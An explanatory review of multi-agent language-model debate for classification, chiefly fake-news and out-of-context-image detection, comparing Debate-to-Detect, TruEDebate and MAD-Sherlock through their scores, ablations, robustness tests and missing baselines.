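# Multi-agent debate with assigned roles for classification, and what it misses when meaning depends on image and text together

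## Classification by argument: the basic ideas

In multi-agent debate, several instances of a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text) read and respond to one another's arguments before they settle on an answer or a judge picks one. Researchers first tried it on arithmetic, translation and exam questions. They now also use it for classification, which means giving each item one label from a short fixed list, such as real or fake for a news story, or phishing or legitimate for an email. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 141 studies and found that designers in such applied fields use debate mainly to reduce errors and make the output more trustworthy.

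The same review found no widely accepted definition of debate. Its working definition requires two or more AI agents that discuss the same task and can present opposing arguments over several rounds. This excludes a single model criticising its own answer and a pipeline in which agents do separate subtasks and merely pass on the results.

### A claim, a prompt and a label

A post on Chinese social media claims that drinking high-proof liquor prevents COVID-19 infection. The post comes from a labelled collection called Weibo21, and its correct label is "fake". *Debate-to-Detect* (Han, Zheng and Tang, 2025) uses it as a worked example, and this section does too.

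A conventional classifier learns to tell real from fake from thousands of labelled posts, but a language model can classify without them. The user writes an instruction, called a prompt, that contains the claim, a question and the permitted answers, and then reads the label off the reply. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (Singh, Goyal and Sharma, 2026) uses a prompt that gives the article, asks whether it is real or fake news, and offers two options lettered A and B. Because the answer is a single letter, the experimenter can read off the probability that the model gives to it. Singh and colleagues varied which letter stood for "real" from article to article, since models tend to favour A whatever it stands for.

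In a debate, an agent is one instance of a language model with its own instructions and its own record of the conversation. In most published designs, the agents run on the same underlying model. A round is one pass in which each agent contributes once. In some designs the agents take turns, so the second has already read the first's message. In others they all write at once and read each other's messages in the next round. The transcript is the written record of the debate. A judge is an agent or person who reads the transcript and gives the verdict. Motger and colleagues found a single judge agent in 38.4% of designs, and voting is a common alternative.

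For the liquor post, one agent argues that the claim is real, citing anecdotes and a doctor's endorsement. Another argues that it is fake because the quotation distorts the original interview. The judge reads both arguments and answers "fake".

### What one model can do alone

A debate takes many calls to a model, so it should be compared with methods that ask one model for the label and use less computation. In direct prompting, which uses the least, the model sees the claim and answers. Step-by-step prompting, or chain of thought, asks the model to write out its reasoning before the label. In self-reflection, the model criticises its own answer and revises it, repeating this until it finds nothing more to improve. Reasoning and self-reflection can improve accuracy considerably even with a single agent. With GPT-4o on Weibo21, Han and colleagues measured 67.1% correct labels for direct prompting,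 74.0% for step-by-step reasoning and 76.3% for self-reflection.

Self-consistency samples several answers to the same prompt independently and takes the most common one. Language models generate words partly at random, so each sample can contain different reasoning and end in a different label. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) drew 40 samples per question and found higher arithmetic accuracy than with a single chain of reasoning on all four models they tried.

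If each sample has a 70% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the majority of three samples is right with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or about 78%. But samples from one model share that model's misconceptions. If the model learned the false idea that alcohol in the bloodstream kills viruses, most of the 40 samples may repeat the mistake, and the majority answer will then be wrong. Debate is supposed to correct such errors by giving agents reasons to change their answers, which counting votes can't do. Researchers disagree about whether it does so often enough to beat sampling with the same amount of computation.

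### Where debate came from

Two papers from May 2023 set the pattern for most later designs. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposed what is now the standard symmetric debate, in which all agents have the same task and may change their answers freely. Each agent first answers alone, then receives the other agents' answers and reasoning with an instruction to update its own answer. The procedure can repeat for any number of rounds, but most of the paper's experiments used three agents and two rounds.

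In one example from Du and colleagues, a treasure chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent first answers that there are 225 gems, and another answers 595. After reading the second solution, the first agent corrects its count of rubies but still miscounts the emeralds and arrives at 560. A round later it accepts 595, the correct total. On arithmetic problems, debate scored 81.8%, compared with 67.0% for a single agent, 72.1% for self-reflection and 69.0% for a majority vote among agents. On grade-school word problems, debate beat majority voting by only four points, 85.0% to 81.0%, and the margins of error overlap. Du and colleagues also found cases where every agent began with a wrong answer and the group still reached the right one, which no vote over the first answers could have done.

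In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) argued that once a model has become confident in an answer, it produces no new ideas through self-reflection, even if the answer is wrong. They called this problem "Degeneration-of-Thought" and used debate to address it. An affirmative debater gives its view, a negative debater is instructed to disagree, and a judge decides after each round whether the debate has produced a solution. If it has not by the last permitted round, the judge extracts the best answer from the transcript.

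Their example is a puzzle about how many revolutions a circle makes when it rolls once around another circle three times its radius. Reflecting alone, the model checks its formula, finds it correct and repeats the intuitive answer of three. In the debate, the negative side points out that the trip around the larger circle adds one more turn, and the judge accepts four. On 200 such counter-intuitive questions, GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy rose from 26.0% to 37.0% with debate, compared with 27.5% with self-reflection and 29.5% with self-consistency. GPT-4 scored 51.0% without debate, so switching to the stronger model raised accuracy more than adding debate did.

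In translation tests, Liang and colleagues found that some pressure to disagree was necessary, but that telling debaters to disagree on every point gave worse results than a milder instruction. They suspected that the debaters had begun arguing to win. The judge also chose the negative side more often, in 124 of 200 debates when all the agents were GPT-4. This preference may do no harm in translation, where the second speaker's role is to repair the first attempt. In classification, each side stands for a label, so a judge that favours one side biases the result towards that side's label.

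Later work supports the diagnosis, at least for mathematics. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined eight reasoning models, which write long deliberations before they answer. Over 90% of the reflections after a first candidate answer left it unchanged, and usually less than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. Many of the first answers were correct, so those were rightly left alone. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports that when DeepSeek-R1 checked its answers after giving them, it corrected only five failed ones, all by fixing the format.

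Assigning an agent to disagree may do little to change answers. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had committees of two or three recent models debate 50 opinion questions. Members ended with the option they had started with in over 90% of comparisons. Secretly instructing one member to oppose the other raised the share of changed options only from 6.4% to 7.7%. The questions have no correct answer, so the result does not show that debate fails to repair mistakes, but it does show that agents can disagree at length without changing their answers.

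### Four ways in which agents can differ

The negative debater in the design of Liang and colleagues differs from the affirmative one only in the side it must take. Other designs make agents unequal in other respects, and the literature often uses the word "asymmetric" for all of them. Four kinds are worth keeping apart:

- Assigned side: one agent must argue that the liquor claim is real and another that it is fake, whatever either would have answered alone.
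- Task: one agent extracts evidence, another looks for inconsistencies and a third writes the final answer.
- Information: one agent has read the interview with the doctor and the others have not.
- Ability: a small model judges a debate between two larger ones.

Real systems mix asymmetries of task and information. The role-based debate in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) has an evidence reader, a skeptic, a verifier and a synthesizer, each with a different task. The agents also have different information, because only some can see the supporting context. The rest must rely on their role and the debate so far.

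Gaps in information and gaps in ability are the easiest to confuse. Sharing the missing document closes a gap in information but not a gap in ability. The distinction matters most in research on debate as a way for weaker judges to supervise stronger models. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) tested both kinds of gap and found that debate had a clear advantage over letting the judge answer directly only in reading tasks where the debaters had information that the judge lacked. Ability is also harder to measure. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) relies on general benchmark scores, the use of non-expert human judges and the judges' measured accuracy before the debate, and describes the result as an imperfect proxy.

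### Counting right and wrong labels

To compare any of these methods, one has to count errors, and the two possible errors are not equally serious. Take "fake" as the positive class, the one the classifier is looking for, and suppose that it reads 1,000 posts of which 100 are fake:

| | Classifier answers "fake" | Classifier answers "real" |
|---|---|---|
| Post is fake | 80 true positives | 20 false negatives |
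| Post is real | 40 false positives | 860 true negatives |

Accuracy is the share of all labels that are correct, here (80 + 860) / 1,000, or 94%. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are fake, 80 / 120, or 67%. Recall is the share of fake posts that the classifier flags, 80 / 100, or 80%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 73%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two, so a classifier cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything or almost nothing.

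Accuracy can mislead when one class is rare. If 90% of posts are real, a classifier that always answers "real" scores 90% but catches no fakes. This problem largely disappears on a balanced test set. The cleaned version of Weibo21 that Han and colleagues used has 2,373 fake and 2,461 real posts, and their accuracy and F1 figures for direct prompting differ by less than 0.2 points.

### Four meanings of robustness

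Papers on debate often claim robustness, meaning that the classifier keeps giving correct labels when something disturbs it. The disturbances vary, and success against one is weak evidence of success against others.

Even mild changes in wording or order, which should make no difference, can greatly alter a model's answers. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for models that moderate content, the small model OLMo-2-7B missed 80% of the items it should have flagged on one test set and raised false alarms on 3% of the rest. Swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" changed these rates to 2% and 73%. Because an average over many items can hide such reversals, *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) also reports "reliable accuracy", which counts a question as correct only if the model answers every paraphrase of it correctly. Debates are also sensitive to who speaks first,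 and according to Motger and colleagues, studies of debates with turn-taking rarely control for this.

False context is different because it bears on the answer. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, presented a misleading passage in the prompt as extra information. A false passage relevant to the question lowered a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points, while irrelevant passages typically lowered it by no more than six.

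An adversary can also rewrite the item being classified. Singh and colleagues tested models on news articles that kept their facts but changed their style, so that fake stories read like CNN or *The New York Times* and real ones read like a tabloid. On one collection, the strongest of four such attacks cut LLaMA-3-8B's accuracy from 87% to 37%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, while the models' confidence stayed near 95%. In a separate comparison, sensational and emotional rewrites caused nearly all the drop in accuracy, and neutral ones had little effect. All three models were small (seven or eight billion parameters), and it remains open whether such rewrites would also reduce accuracy on tasks other than judging truth.

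The last kind concerns new topics and dates. A model may label an old rumour correctly because its training text included the debunking. To avoid this, Han and colleagues collected 596 Chinese news items from January to April 2025, after their model's training data ended.

### When the evidence includes a picture

So far the item to classify has been a piece of text, but many misleading posts pair text with a photograph, often an unaltered one. For example, a genuine picture of people queuing outside a liquor shop in a northern Chinese city might carry the caption "Residents queue for strong liquor as the virus spreads, January 2020", although it was taken at a summer festival five years earlier. This is called an out-of-context image, meaning an unaltered image paired with text that misstates what it shows, or where or when it was taken.

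The photograph is authentic, and people may well have queued for liquor that January, so the image and the caption each look plausible alone. But everyone in the picture is wearing short sleeves, which conflicts with the month in the caption. Evidence that lies in the relation between two kinds of input is called a cross-modal cue. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input and answers in text, can in principle detect such a cue.

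Debate makes this harder, because agents almost always communicate in words. Motger and colleagues reviewed 151 debate designs from 141 studies and found that 99.3% exchange natural-language text, but they left out tasks such as image recognition, so the figure is weak evidence about designs made for pictures. A debate is text-centric if its agents exchange only words, whether or not they can see the image. If the first agent describes the photograph as "a queue outside a liquor shop", the description is accurate but omits the sleeves. An agent or judge who reads only the transcript can then argue about the shop, the virus and the date for many rounds without learning the one detail that determines the label.

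## How a debate with assigned sides reaches a verdict on a news claim

Debate-to-Detect, the system behind the liquor example, stages a debate between two teams about a news item and labels the item using scores from a panel of judges. Han and colleagues modelled it on fact-checking and formal debate. They published the prompts and tested most of the parts separately, so readers can see where the gains come from. The system needs no labelled training posts because all of its behaviour comes from instructions to one model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. It reads only text, so it cannot check a photograph against its caption.

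### Setting up the teams

The model is prompted to name the claim's topic in one or two words, such as "politics" or "health", and then, in a second prompt, to write a professional profile of three or four sentences to suit that topic. The profile goes at the start of an agent's instructions. One of the health profiles describes a communications expert who has worked for a decade with healthcare professionals, researchers and policymakers. Such a profile adds no medical knowledge, since GPT-4o plays every part, but it may steer the model towards the field's vocabulary and standards of evidence.

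Each team has four debaters. The affirmative team must argue that the claim is real, the negative team must argue that it is fake, and no debater may change sides. The prompt that produces the profiles includes a stage of the debate, which suggests that each team has one debater per stage. With the six judges, there are 14 agents in total.

Fixed sides give each label an advocate, even when GPT-4o alone would have given the same answer every time. They also mean that one team always argues for something false. In the symmetric debate of Du and colleagues, an agent that noticed its own mistake could change its answer. Here the affirmative debaters must keep defending the liquor claim whatever they read, so only the judges can correct a mistake.

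### Four stages and a shared summary

Each stage before the judgement has its own prompt. In the opening statement, a debater builds a case for the assigned side. In the rebuttal, the debater has to identify the main weaknesses and inconsistencies in the opponent's argument. In the free debate, the debaters address unresolved contradictions and may bring in new evidence. The closing statement sums up the team's best points and ends with a decisive claim that the team's side is right.

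In the liquor debate, the negative team answers the anecdotes with epidemiological reasoning and saves its point about the doctor's interview for the rebuttal. The affirmative team replies that the mainstream media cannot be trusted, an argument that Han and colleagues recognise from real misinformation. Later, the affirmative team gives traditional Chinese spirits as an example of a strong enough drink. The negative team counters with the ethanol concentrations that the World Health Organization says inactivate the virus.

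The agents can't look anything up. The interview and the ethanol thresholds come from what GPT-4o learned in training, and if a debater invents a source, its opponents can only object using what the same model learned. *Beyond Detection* (Han, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor, ED2D, that retrieves evidence from Wikipedia during the debate.

Before each turn, the speaker receives a compressed summary of the debate so far, called the shared memory, instead of the full transcript. The model that writes the summary is prompted to keep the main claim, the arguments and evidence on both sides, notable rebuttals and any unresolved contradictions. This keeps later prompts short and discourages repetition. However, later speakers lose any detail the summary omits, unless it is also in the news item, which the debaters continue to see. The judges' published prompt contains the summary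 but not the news item, so they know the wording of the post only as far as the summary preserves it.

### How five judges divide 35 points

After the closing statements, one judge writes a neutral summary of the debate to accompany the verdict. The other five judges each score a single dimension. Every judge has seven points to divide between the two sides in whole numbers, according to how convincingly each side supports its position "relative to the truth". The liquor debate produced these scores:

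| Dimension | Affirmative ("real") | Negative ("fake") |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 2 | 5 |
| Source reliability | 1 | 6 |
| Reasoning quality | 2 | 5 |
| Clarity | 3 | 4 |
| Ethics | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 10 | 25 |

The negative side wins 25 to 10, so the label is "fake". The affirmative side comes closest on clarity, which Han and colleagues attribute to its style.

Five judges each hand out seven whole points, for a total of 35. Because 35 is odd, the two sides cannot tie, and the narrowest result is 18 to 17. With six judges, the total would be 42, and the sides could tie at 21 each.

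The rule also counts how strongly each judge prefers a side, so a minority can win. If three judges score 4:3 for "real" and two score 1:6, the totals are 14 and 21 and the label is "fake". Clarity and ethics carry the same weight as factuality. If the factuality judge scores a claim 2:5 and the other four judges each score it 4:3, the totals are 18 and 17, and the system labels the claim "real" although the factuality judge clearly favored "fake". Because the system must choose a winner, it cannot answer that the evidence is insufficient.

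### Results with GPT-4o

Han and colleagues tested the system on the cleaned Weibo21 posts, which average 100 words, and on FakeNewsDataset, which combines two English collections and has 466 fake and 466 real articles averaging 212 words. Their plain debate has two debaters with generic profiles, who argue opposite sides for four rounds before a single judge. They also trained BERT and RoBERTa, two small language models from before the chatbot era, on labelled examples. The table gives F1 in percent:

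| Method | Weibo21 | FakeNewsDataset |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 67.28 | 67.09 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 74.02 | 73.07 |
| Self-reflection | 76.00 | 73.40 |
| Plain two-sided debate | 76.52 | 74.97 |
| Debate-to-Detect | 81.97 | 81.94 |
| BERT, trained on labels | 77.77 | 77.96 |
| RoBERTa, trained on labels | 80.58 | 80.71 |

Self-reflection, which uses a single model with no opponent, beats direct prompting by 8.7 points on Weibo21 and 6.3 on FakeNewsDataset. Plain debate adds only 0.5 and 1.6 points to self-reflection's scores. On FakeNewsDataset the gain is about ten correct labels among 932 articles, which could easily be chance. The full system adds a further 5.5 and 7.0 points to plain debate, so having two copies of GPT-4o argue does not by itself explain the improvement.

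Debate-to-Detect beats RoBERTa by only a little more than one point on each collection. In later tests by Han, Ma and colleagues, RoBERTa scored slightly higher, with an F1 of 82.19 against 81.94 on FakeNewsDataset and 77.09 against 76.89 on 448 claims that the fact-checking site Snopes examined in the first half of 2025. Where labelled examples are available, a small trained classifier therefore does about as well with a tiny fraction of the computation. Debate is more useful where there are no labels, or where somebody wants to read the arguments.

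On the 596 Chinese news items published after GPT-4o's training data ended, direct prompting reached 74.5% accuracy (F1 68.5), plain debate 78.7% (F1 73.9) and the full system 83.9% (F1 79.8). So the advantage does not depend on GPT-4o having memorised the correct labels. Han and colleagues also checked that none of the 254 fake items had appeared word for word in indexed sources before June 2024, but old rumours often return in new words, which a search for exact matches would miss. These items may also be easier than those in Weibo21, since direct prompting did better on them.

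### Where the gain comes from

Han and colleagues used ablation, removing one part at a time to find out what it contributes. In separate tests, they replaced the expert profiles with a generic one, the stages with four rounds of undivided discussion, and the five-part scoring with a judgement on factuality alone.

| Version | F1 on Weibo21 | F1 on FakeNewsDataset |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 81.97 | 81.94 |
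| Generic profiles | 78.72 (−3.25) | 78.45 (−3.49) |
| No separate stages | 79.98 (−1.99) | 78.56 (−3.38) |
| Factuality judgement only | 78.36 (−3.61) | 76.84 (−5.10) |

Every reduced version still beats plain debate, and the judging matters most on both collections. The losses cannot be read as shares of the total gain, because on Weibo21 they add up to 8.9 points while the full system beats plain debate by only 5.5. The parts must therefore overlap in what they do.

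A panel that also considers clarity and ethics judges truth better than one that considers only factuality, perhaps because fake stories tend to be unclear or manipulative. But the full system also collects five separate judgements, so the gain may come from combining several opinions, whatever they are about. Han and colleagues did not include a panel of five judges who all scored factuality under differently worded prompts, which would help to separate the two explanations.

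A second experiment also suggests that the judges are important. On FakeNewsDataset, the authors replaced GPT-4o at one stage at a time with either a weaker model, GPT-3.5-turbo, or a stronger one, GPT-4.1. The unmodified system had an F1 score of 81.55, slightly lower than in the main results. GPT-4.1 raised the score at every stage and GPT-3.5-turbo lowered it, with the largest changes at the judgement stage, where F1 rose by 3.03 points with the stronger model and fell by 6.87, to about 74.7, with the weaker one. Plain debate scores roughly the same as that lower figure with GPT-4o in every role, so weak judges can cancel the whole benefit of the more elaborate procedure.

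This makes it harder to say how much the debate contributes. A stronger judge may be better at evaluating arguments, or it may have more background knowledge of the news and rely less on the arguments. The obvious control is to give the five judges only the claim, without the debate, and keep the same profiles and scoring rule. If they scored nearly 82, the eight debaters would be adding little. None of the published comparisons includes this control.

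### Speaking order, side labels and the number of rounds

Han and colleagues used 100 fake and 100 real articles from FakeNewsDataset to test whether the verdict depends on which team speaks first or what the teams are called. They ran each debate with the speaking order reversed, and again with the teams renamed "Supporter" and "Skeptic", and recorded how much the scores changed on the 35-point scale.

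| Change | Same verdict, score moved by up to 5 | Same verdict, score moved by 5 to 10 | Different verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order reversed, fake articles | 90 | 3 | 7 |
| Order reversed, real articles | 93 | 2 | 5 |
| Teams renamed, fake articles | 94 | 1 | 5 |
| Teams renamed, real articles | 96 | 0 | 4 |

Reversing the order changed 12 of 200 verdicts (6%), and renaming the teams changed nine. In all 21 cases the score moved by five points or less, so these decisions were already close. The paper concludes that the system is robust to both changes, which is clearly true for most articles.

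GPT-4o generates the speeches partly at random, so some verdicts would change if the same debate ran twice. Without that repeat run, one cannot tell how many of the 12 reversals the speaking order caused. The results also don't show whether the reversals all favoured the first speaker, which would be a bias, or split evenly, which would look more like noise.

Speaking order does bias other panels. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, had a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert, all played by GPT-5.5 Chat, decide whether a claim followed from the evidence supplied with it. Ji ran all six speaking orders on six datasets. The gap in accuracy between the best and worst orders was 1.6 to 4 points on five datasets and 8 points on the sixth, a set of scientific claims. The panel leaned towards "not supported" when the skeptic spoke first and the other way when the advocate did. The roles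 and task differ from those in Debate-to-Detect, so this result does not contradict the test by Han and colleagues, but it is a reason to report the direction of any bias.

The best number of debate rounds seems to depend on the length of the text. Han and colleagues tested debates of one to six rounds on 50 articles from each of four length bands. A one-round debate has only opening statements. A two-round debate adds closing statements, a three-round debate adds rebuttals, and debates of four to six rounds add one to three rounds of free debate. Articles of up to 100 words did best with four rounds, those of 100 to 300 words with five, and those of 300 to 400 words with six. Going past the best number of rounds could lower the score, particularly for short texts.

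A longer article plausibly contains more to argue about. But with 50 articles per band, one changed label moves accuracy by two points, and the paper picks the best setting using the same articles on which it measures accuracy. The rounds also differ in kind, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of adding a third round from the effect of that round being a rebuttal. The main results use four rounds for every article.

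### What the comparison lacks

Debate-to-Detect uses far more computation than the methods it outperforms. If each team speaks once per stage, a verdict takes eight speeches and six calls to judges, plus the calls that write the profiles and compress the memory. Direct prompting takes one call. The paper acknowledges this as a limitation and also considers whether the system performs better only because it processes more text.

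Their answer is an experiment on prompt length. In the original setting, the prompts of Debate-to-Detect ran to 480 tokens (words or pieces of words) and those of plain debate to 226. The authors shortened the former and lengthened the latter in two steps:

| Prompt tokens, Debate-to-Detect / plain debate | F1, Debate-to-Detect | F1, plain debate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 480 / 226 | 81.97 | 76.52 | 5.45 |
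| 428 / 276 | 81.60 | 77.55 | 4.05 |
| 354 / 319 | 80.44 | 77.92 | 2.52 |

Han and colleagues read this as evidence that the gain comes from the structure of the debate and not from the volume of text. But more than half of the gap disappears once the prompts are of similar length. A gap of 2.5 points remains, and the experiment does not equalise total computation, since one system has a single judge and the other has six agents.

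More important, the Debate-to-Detect paper has no baseline that uses the same computation on one model, such as self-consistency (a majority vote) over 14 or more GPT-4o samples per claim. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* that work on multi-role fact-checking often lacks such baselines. In their experiment, a vote of five did as well as added roles with similar computation. The Debate-to-Detect results therefore show that the full system beats one call to GPT-4o or one model revising its own answer, but not that 14 agents do better by debating than by voting.

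The choice of test items also raises the scores. Before the main experiments, Han and colleagues dropped the longest 5% of texts from both collections and removed Weibo21 posts that they considered ambiguous or unverifiable. Together, these steps removed 917 of the 5,751 posts, or 16%. Many of the removals are easy to defend. Their examples include "It's heartbreaking!", labeled fake in Weibo21, and "Repost on Weibo", labeled real, and debate cannot establish whether either is true. Other removed posts are ordinary claims that lack context, such as "Zhejiang has announced the school reopening date", and a system that monitors social media would encounter many of these.

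On the complete Weibo21 collection, the F1 of Debate-to-Detect falls from 81.97 to 76.79. The loss is mostly in recall, which drops from 82.6% to 72.2%, so the system misses more than a quarter of the fake posts. Direct prompting falls by about as much, from 67.28 to 61.99. Cleaning the data therefore makes the absolute scores higher than they would be in use but leaves the system's lead over direct prompting almost unchanged, at just under 15 points. On FakeNewsDataset, where the cleaning removed only long texts, restoring them makes little difference, and the system scores 81.38. The paper does not test plain debate or self-reflection on the complete collections, so it is unknown whether the smaller, more interesting gaps between those methods and Debate-to-Detect would hold there.

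### TruEDebate: a trained component gives the verdict

If the judgement matters most, one option is to train the judge, as Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) did with TruEDebate (TED) in *The Truth Becomes Clearer Through Debate!* They kept the two opposed teams but replaced the scoring panel with a classifier that learns from labelled articles how debates about real and fake news differ.

The debate follows a format from competitive debating, with opening statements, then cross-examination and rebuttal, then closing statements. The debaters are instances of GPT-4o-mini, a smaller, cheaper version of GPT-4o. Afterwards a synthesis agent, also a language model, writes a report on the debate. It is prompted to consider whether the news contains specific and verifiable details, cites reliable sources, could be confirmed through other channels, and is neutral or emotional in tone. Considering tone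 may be a weakness, because Singh and colleagues misled models by rewriting fake stories in the style of a respectable newspaper. Liu and colleagues did not test TED against such rewrites.

The verdict comes from the analysis agent, which is a trained network rather than a language model given instructions. It works in four steps.

1. BERT turns each contribution to the debate into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. The network attaches a second vector, the role embedding, which records who was speaking, for example the opening speaker of one team. The same sentence can therefore count differently depending on the role of its author.
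2. The contributions become the nodes of a graph. Fixed links connect contributions that follow or answer one another, such as a question and its rebuttal.
3. A graph attention network updates each node with information from its neighbours. The new vector for node i is σ(Σⱼ αᵢⱼ W hⱼ), where hⱼ is the vector of a neighbour j, W is a learned matrix, αᵢⱼ is a weight that expresses how relevant j is to i, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. After several such updates, a node reflects a stretch of the debate and not just one speech.
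4. The network averages all the nodes into one vector for the whole debate, combines it with a vector for the news article, and outputs a probability for "real" and one for "fake".

Training adjusts the weights so that these probabilities match the known labels. The language models that conduct the debate stay as they are.

In the last step, the network combines the article and the debate through attention, which distributes weights adding up to one over the available items. In the published equations, the only item is the averaged debate vector, so it receives the full weight whatever the article contains. Taken literally, the equations give the article no direct influence on the verdict, and it counts only through what the debaters said about it. The article was meant to have a direct influence, and the code may well differ from the equations.

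Liu and colleagues tested TED on two collections that earlier researchers had cleared of duplicates and split by date, so that the test articles are more recent than the training articles. ARG-CN comes from Weibo21 and ARG-EN from GossipCop, a collection of English celebrity news. The measure is macro F1, the average of the F1 for real news and the F1 for fake news, given here in percent:

| Method | ARG-EN | ARG-CN |
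|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted directly | 69.1 | 72.5 |
| ChatEval, a discussion among untrained agents | 73.8 | 69.4 |
| BERT, trained on labels | 76.5 | 75.3 |
| ARG, a trained model that draws on a language model's reasoning | 79.0 | 78.4 |
| TED | 80.3 | 79.5 |
| TED without the debate | 78.0 | 76.7 |
| TED without the synthesis agent | 79.2 | 77.1 |
| TED without the analysis agent | 72.9 | 73.7 |

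TED has the highest score on both collections, but it leads ARG, which doesn't use debate, by only 1.3 and 1.1 points. Its 89.2% overall accuracy on ARG-EN is less impressive than it sounds, because 81% of the test articles are real. Its F1 on the fake articles in that collection is 67.4.

Without its trained analysis agent, TED loses 7.4 points on ARG-EN and 5.8 on ARG-CN and falls below plain BERT, which reads only the article. Without the debate, it loses 2.3 and 2.8 points. The debate therefore helps the classifier, but the training helps two to three times as much. ChatEval's performance is consistent with this, since its agents discuss the article without any trained component and do worse on ARG-CN than GPT-4o-mini answering alone.

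The choice of debater model hardly matters by comparison. When Liu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with the open-weight models Qwen 2.5 or Llama 3.1, macro F1 on ARG-EN stayed between 78.7 and 79.4. Llama with 70 billion parameters scored only 0.3 points higher than Llama with eight billion. A trained judge can apparently classify claims about as well from mediocre speeches as from good ones.

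TED needed 3,884 labelled articles to train for English and 5,204 for Chinese, whereas Debate-to-Detect needs none and can move to a new topic immediately. In Debate-to-Detect, readers can also see the points on each dimension that determine the label. TED provides the debate and the synthesis report as reasons, but the label comes from a network whose weights nobody can read as an argument. The design allows the report to favour one side while the network chooses the other.

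## Fixed opposition, critics and free discussion compared

Debate-to-Detect and TED both give each team a side to defend. Neither system was tested against a version in which the same agents start without a side and may change their minds, so the tests cannot show whether fixed sides help. The most direct comparison comes from research on out-of-context images. *LLM-Consensus* (Lakara, Channing and colleagues, 2024) had instances of a vision-language model debate whether a caption belonged to a news photograph, and tried several arrangements of roles with the same underlying model. The system also goes by its original name, MAD-Sherlock.

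### The arrangements in MAD-Sherlock

The debating agents see both the photograph and the caption. The test pairs come from NewsCLIPpings, a collection based on captioned photographs from the BBC, *The Guardian*, *USA Today* and *The Washington Post*. In half of the pairs, a similar photograph from another story replaces the original, which makes the pair misleading.

Before the debate, the system submits the photograph to Bing Visual Search, takes the text of the top three web pages that show it, and has a language model, Llama-13B, summarise that text. Each agent's first prompt includes the summary. For the picture of the liquor queue, the search might return a report on the summer festival. The agents could then compare the report with the caption even if they hadn't noticed the sleeves of the people in the picture. If the search finds nothing, the agents have only the photograph, its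 caption and what they learned in training.

The symmetric arrangement works like the debates of Du and colleagues, except that the agents take turns to reply, which is why Lakara and colleagues call it an asynchronous debate. The agents stop when they agree or after three rounds. The prompts present each agent's partner as a human.

This discussion is not entirely free of pressure. The first version of *MAD-Sherlock* (Lakara, Sock and colleagues, 2024) reported that agents tended to give in and repeat the other agent's answer, especially when they thought their partner was human. The prompt for later rounds therefore includes the instruction "DO NOT simply agree with me without proper reasoning".

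In the actor-skeptic arrangement, only the actor decides on a label. The skeptic looks for logical errors in the actor's argument and asks follow-up questions. In the judged debate, the agents defend opposite answers and may not switch. A judge decides from the transcript, without access to all the retrieved information. Lakara and colleagues also tried a "debate with disambiguation", in which every agent answers, criticises and writes queries about unclear points, which the system then looks up on the web.

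### Which agents had the search results

The team compared the arrangements on 1,000 test pairs, using the open vision-language model LLaVA. "Misinformation" is the positive class, and the figures are percentages:

| Arrangement | Search results | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, partner presented as human | Yes | 86.2 | 82.6 | 90.6 |
| Symmetric, partner presented as human | No | 77.1 | 68.4 | 89.3 |
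| Symmetric, partner presented as AI | Not stated | 75.2 | 54.5 | 86.4 |
| Debate with disambiguation | Yes | 77.8 | 74.7 | 82.6 |
| Actor-skeptic | Yes | 69.5 | 66.1 | 69.4 |
| Judged debate, fixed sides | Debaters only | 66.7 | 66.7 | 61.5 |

The actor-skeptic and judged debates are best compared with the 86.2% that symmetric debate reached with image search, rather than the 77.1% it reached without. The later version of the paper does not say whether these two debates used the search. In the first version, however, after noting how much the search helped, Lakara and colleagues wrote that all the set-ups that followed used external information in their first prompt. That sentence most naturally covers the actor-skeptic, judged and disambiguation debates. Against 86.2%, the actor-skeptic debate is 16.7 points worse and the judged debate 19.5 points worse. Both did worse with search results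 than symmetric debate did without them.

The evidence that agents do better when they believe their partner is human is much weaker. The gap is only 1.9 points, and the figures for the AI version are inconsistent. On a balanced test, a precision of 54.5% and a recall of 86.4% imply an accuracy of about 57%, not the reported 75.2%. In the other rows, the reported accuracy is within about three points of what precision and recall would imply on a balanced test.

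### Why free discussion might have won

Lakara and colleagues blame the judged debate's poor result on the fixed sides, which stop agents from correcting themselves and may confuse the judge. They attribute the actor-skeptic result to a lack of pooled opinions. When two equal agents debate, the final answer can draw on both of their opinions, but the skeptic never proposes a label.

Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment does not isolate either. In the judged debate, unlike the symmetric one, the sides are fixed and a third agent decides, with less evidence than the debaters have. Any of these differences could have lowered the score. A judge with the photograph and the search results might have done much better with the same debaters. Separating the causes would also require a free debate decided by the same poorly informed judge, which the paper does not include.

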